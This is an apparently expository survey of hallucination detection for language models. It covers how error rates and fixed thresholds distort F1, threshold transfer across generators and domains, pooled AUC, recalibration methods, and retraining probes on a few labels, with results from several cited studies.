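A detector that flags 70% of false spans and 10% of true ones multiplies the odds that a flagged span is false by 7. If half the spans are false, the odds that an alarm is right are 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5%. If only one span in fifty is false, the odds are 1 to 7, or 12.5%. To reach 87.5% at that lower rate, the detector would have to flag just 0.2% of true spans while still catching 70% of false ones.

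If a newer generator makes fewer errors, the same detector will raise mostly false alarms on its text, even if the detector's AUC is unchanged. Raising the threshold would remove many of these false alarms, but the detector would also miss more errors.

Even on text with many errors, using a threshold to block hallucinations also blocks many correct answers. Obeso's group had Llama-3.3-70B answer short factual questions and made it decline whenever the detector scored any token above a threshold. Without the detector, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold raised the share of attempted answers that were right, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

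### Fixed thresholds and changing error rates

In *Grounding Probes*, the probe on the 14B observer gives each whole response one score. At a threshold of 0.5, which is close to the best for the pooled test data, it has an F1 of 0.763 on the pooled responses, 35% of which contain a hallucination. At the same threshold, F1 falls to about 0.40 on responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, 9% and 10% of which contain hallucinations, although the AUCs are still 0.81 and 0.82.

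Most of that drop probably occurs because these two generators hallucinate less often. For example, a detector with 80% recall and a 16% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.76 when 35% of responses contain a hallucination and 0.47 when 9% do. The probe's somewhat weaker ranking on these generators could explain the rest. The probe is still useful there, since flagging every GPT-4 response would give an F1 of 0.17.

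The effect is more extreme in *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), which tests six detection methods on whole answers by four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models answered 50 questions from each of three datasets. They got 93% wrong on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1 on one dataset and applied it to all three. The table gives the average F1 over the six methods, and its last row gives the F1 for flagging every answer.

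| Threshold from | Tested on TruthfulQA | Tested on Natural Questions | Tested on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Natural Questions | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| No threshold, flag everything | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Cherif concludes that differences in error rates dominate the transfer results, and the last row supports this. Flagging everything beats the transferred thresholds on both datasets with many errors, even though thresholds seem to transfer well between them. Even the threshold tuned on TruthfulQA scores lower there than flagging everything, so the tuning missed a trivial solution. The results for ARC-Challenge rest on only five wrong answers. This test gives good reason not to compare F1 scores across datasets, but little evidence about how well thresholds transfer for a detector that works.

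### When the scores themselves shift

A threshold can also fail when error rates are similar. The clearest example is in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026), which scores individual tokens with a detector called InnerExpert. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. InnerExpert uses signals such as the uncertainty of the router's choice and how much the chosen experts' outputs differ, along with summaries of the hidden states and attention.

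Fonseca's group trained InnerExpert on answers to 2024 and 2025 news questions from the RealTimeQA dataset and chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the same data. They then tested it on questions from 2026 and on four other datasets. The next table compares two versions for Gemma-4-26B, one using XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the other using logistic regression.

| Test set | XGBoost AUC | XGBoost F1 | Logistic AUC | Logistic F1 |
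|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealTimeQA, 2026 | 0.805 | 0.782 | 0.759 | 0.751 |
| SQuAD | 0.802 | 0.139 | 0.785 | 0.705 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.767 | 0.168 | 0.740 | 0.730 |
| FreshQA | 0.711 | 0.175 | 0.705 | 0.648 |
| NQ-Open | 0.678 | 0.116 | 0.635 | 0.629 |

The XGBoost version ranks tokens almost equally well on SQuAD and on the new RealTimeQA questions, but its F1 is 0.139 on SQuAD and 0.782 on RealTimeQA. Its scores on SQuAD were probably too low for the threshold. Unless most of its alarms on SQuAD were false, an F1 of 0.139 means that it caught only about 8% of the hallucinated tokens. Different error rates can't easily explain the gap in F1, because 43% of Gemma's SQuAD answers and 54% of its RealTimeQA answers contain a hallucination.

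The logistic version has a lower AUC than the XGBoost version on every dataset, but its threshold carries over much better, so someone who picked a detector by AUC would have chosen the version with the worse threshold. One possible reason for the difference is that Fonseca and colleagues chose each threshold on the same examples they used to train the classifier. A large set of decision trees can fit its training data very closely and give those examples more extreme scores than it gives new text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the XGBoost threshold still worked on new questions from RealTimeQA.

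One baseline, which uses attention weights, had an F1 of exactly zero on the 2026 RealTimeQA questions. Fonseca's group attribute this to an unstable threshold rather than a lack of signal. But the baseline's AUC on those questions was 0.37 for Gemma and 0.27 for the other model tested, so it usually scored correct tokens above hallucinated ones, which moving the threshold would not fix.

A larger test of threshold transfer comes from outside hallucination detection. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted probes in each of 20 domains to detect when a model complies with a request, then applied each probe to the other 19. Ranking transferred well, with an AUC of at least 0.79 for all 380 pairs. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate gave a median rate of 7% in the new domain, but the rate was at least 26% in the worst 5% of cases, which an average over domains can hide.

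Whether a threshold transfers also depends on how the detector combines token scores. If an answer's score is the highest of its token scores, a threshold set on short answers would flag too many long ones. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, recommends that researchers report every result with its calibration method and rule for combining scores. It also finds that more supervision often improves accuracy on familiar data but makes detectors less portable.

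### How pooling can lower or raise the AUC

A service that answers questions on many subjects would ideally use one threshold for all of them. Whether a single threshold can work depends on how scores compare across subjects, and a pooled AUC partly measures this. It is a weighted average over all pairs of groups:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}}=\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\,A_{ab}$$

Here $A_{ab}$ is the chance that a false item from group $a$ scores higher than a true item from group $b$, and $w_{ab}$ is the share of all false-true pairs that are of this kind. When $a=b$, $A_{ab}$ is the AUC within that group. The other terms compare items from different groups and can make the pooled AUC lower or higher than the AUCs within groups.

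Suppose a detector scores a true mathematical answer 10 and a false one 11, while a true historical date gets 5 and a false one 6. The AUC is 1.0 within each domain. When the domains are pooled, the false date scores lower than the true mathematical answer, so the detector ranks one of the four true-false pairs wrongly and the AUC falls to 0.75. No single threshold separates true from false, because one low enough to catch the false date also flags the true mathematical answer.

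Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, found that scores shift between domains for three statistics computed from a model's internal signals. One of these, the hidden score, measures how spread out a text's hidden states are. They had Llama-3.1-8B process template answers to multiplication problems, questions about the year of an event, and word-counting tasks, and made false answers by adding an offset to the correct number. For the largest errors, the best statistic in each domain had an AUC of 0.92 for multiplication, 0.75 for history and 0.65 for counting. With the domains pooled, no statistic did better than 0.60, because average scores differed more between domains than between right and wrong answers.

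Their remedy compares each answer with altered versions of itself. For "Marie Curie was born in 1871", the model would also process the sentence with 1866, 1869, 1870, 1872, 1873 and 1876. If $f$ is the statistic, the new score is

$$f^{*}=\frac{f(\text{answer})-\mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $f$ over the altered versions. A statistic that is high for all multiplication problems is high for the altered versions too, so the subtraction removes the difference between domains. On the smallest errors, the pooled AUC of the hidden score rose from 0.56 to 0.96, and the attention statistic went from 0.55 to 0.89.

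These gains are too large to come only from aligning the domains. Before normalisation, the hidden score had AUCs of 0.88, 0.66 and 0.51 on the same small errors within the three domains. The normalised score itself seems to be a better detector, since it compares the model's signals for the given number with those for nearby numbers. The test may also suit the method unusually well, because when an answer is wrong by 1, 2 or 5, one of the altered versions contains the correct number. Yeats and colleagues used only numerical answers in a fixed template, and extending the method to names or clauses would require plausible substitutes. The method also requires processing six extra versions of every answer.

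Pooling groups raises the AUC when their error rates differ and the detector can tell them apart. For example, Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every business description in RAGTruth. The rule can't rank the responses within any task, but it reached a pooled AUC of 0.71 because error rates differ between tasks.

This is why the pooled AUC of 0.894 in *Grounding Probes* is higher than the per-generator average of 0.857. The average over the three tasks is similar, at 0.859. Response length alone ranks the pooled responses with an AUC of 0.66, but the probe's AUC was still 0.881 when only responses of similar length were compared, so length explains little of its performance.

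### Moving the threshold or recalibrating

There are several ways to adapt a detector to a new generator or domain.

| Remedy | What it needs from the new text | Can it improve the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Labelled true spans, plus false ones to measure recall | No |
| Correction for the error rate | An estimate of the share of false spans | No |
| Recalibration | Labelled spans of both kinds | No |
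| Refitting the probe | More labelled spans of both kinds | Yes |

To set a new threshold for a chosen false positive rate, a developer needs only true spans. For a 10% rate, the developer sorts the spans' scores and puts the threshold just below the top tenth. With 100 independent spans, the actual rate would typically be within about 3 percentage points of the target, and with 900, within about 1 point. Spans from the same answer tend to resemble one another, so in practice the same precision requires more spans.

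Recall is harder to measure when errors are rare. If 2% of spans are false, labelling 1,000 spans yields about 20 false ones. A detector that catches 14 of them has a measured recall of 70%, but its true recall could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

The labels used to set a threshold also have to be more accurate than those that trained the detector. If 20 of 1,000 entities were false, then at the error rates Obeso's group measured, their annotation pipeline would label about 16 of the false entities and 155 of the true ones as hallucinated. A threshold tuned on those labels would mostly fit the pipeline's mistakes.

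Recalibration changes the scores themselves so that they can serve as probabilities. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the spans it scores at 0.8 are false. When only the error rate has changed, a simple correction is enough:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

Here $p$ is the old score, $p'$ is the corrected one, and $\pi$ is the share of false items. *Grounding Probes* weighted hallucinated and correct responses to count equally in training, so $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is effectively 0.5. At GPT-4's error rate of 9.3%, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.09 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.48. The default threshold therefore flags responses that are probably fine. The correction assumes that true and false items each get the same range of scores as before, so it wouldn't have helped the XGBoost detector on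 SQuAD.

If the scores have shifted, Platt scaling can realign them. It fits two numbers, $a$ and $c$, to labelled examples and replaces each score $s$ with $\sigma(as+c)$. As long as $a$ is positive, the order of the scores stays the same. Each domain needs its own fit. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, the probes' average calibration error after Platt scaling (the gap between predicted and actual rates) was 0.023 within a domain and 0.156 in other domains.

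Good calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. In Cherif's benchmark, semantic entropy was the best calibrated of the six methods after a correction that reversed its scores, but its AUC was only 0.53. A detector that gave every answer a score of 0.57, roughly the overall error rate, would be almost perfectly calibrated on the pooled data but couldn't distinguish wrong answers from correct ones.

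### Refitting a probe on a few labels

When the ranking itself fails, the probe needs new training data. Vaddi and Vaddi, whose neuron classifiers did worse than guessing in some new domains, conclude that each domain needs its own labels and a retrained classifier.

Lee and colleagues adapted linear probes on Mistral-7B from one dataset to another with 500 labelled examples from the new one, using supplied answers with one label each. Over six pairs of datasets, the adapted probes had an average AUC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on the full new dataset, or a little under half of the full probes' advantage over guessing. Lee's group describe this as rapid recovery, but an AUC of 0.70 is too low for most uses. The comparison also doesn't include a new probe trained only on the same 500 examples, so it isn't clear that starting from the old probe helped.

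With fewer labels, a simpler probe does better. A linear probe on Mistral-7B has 4,096 weights, and 200 examples are far too few to set them all reliably. Lee's group also tried reducing each hidden state to three numbers, chosen for how strongly they vary with the labels, and fitting the classifier to those. This worked better than the full probe with up to 200 examples, but worse from 500 upwards.

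Labels from the right kind of task seem to help far more than a larger number of labels from another task. In *Grounding Probes*, probes trained on about 15,000 labelled responses with their source documents reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.89, while probes trained on 100,000 to 429,000 question-answering examples without documents reached 0.64 to 0.72 on the same test. The two sets of probes also differed in layer, numerical precision and number of features, but a comparison that removed the difference in features still showed an AUC gap of 0.08 to 0.21.

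For spans in long answers, the closest guide is the number of annotations needed to train a detector from scratch. Obeso's group used 2,000 long answers for each of their three smaller-scale replications, on Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and the LoRA probes reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Nobody seems to have tested how much 50 or 200 annotated answers from a new domain would help a detector already trained on another. The group's released annotations would allow such a test, for example by training a probe without the medical answers and then adding them back a few at a time.
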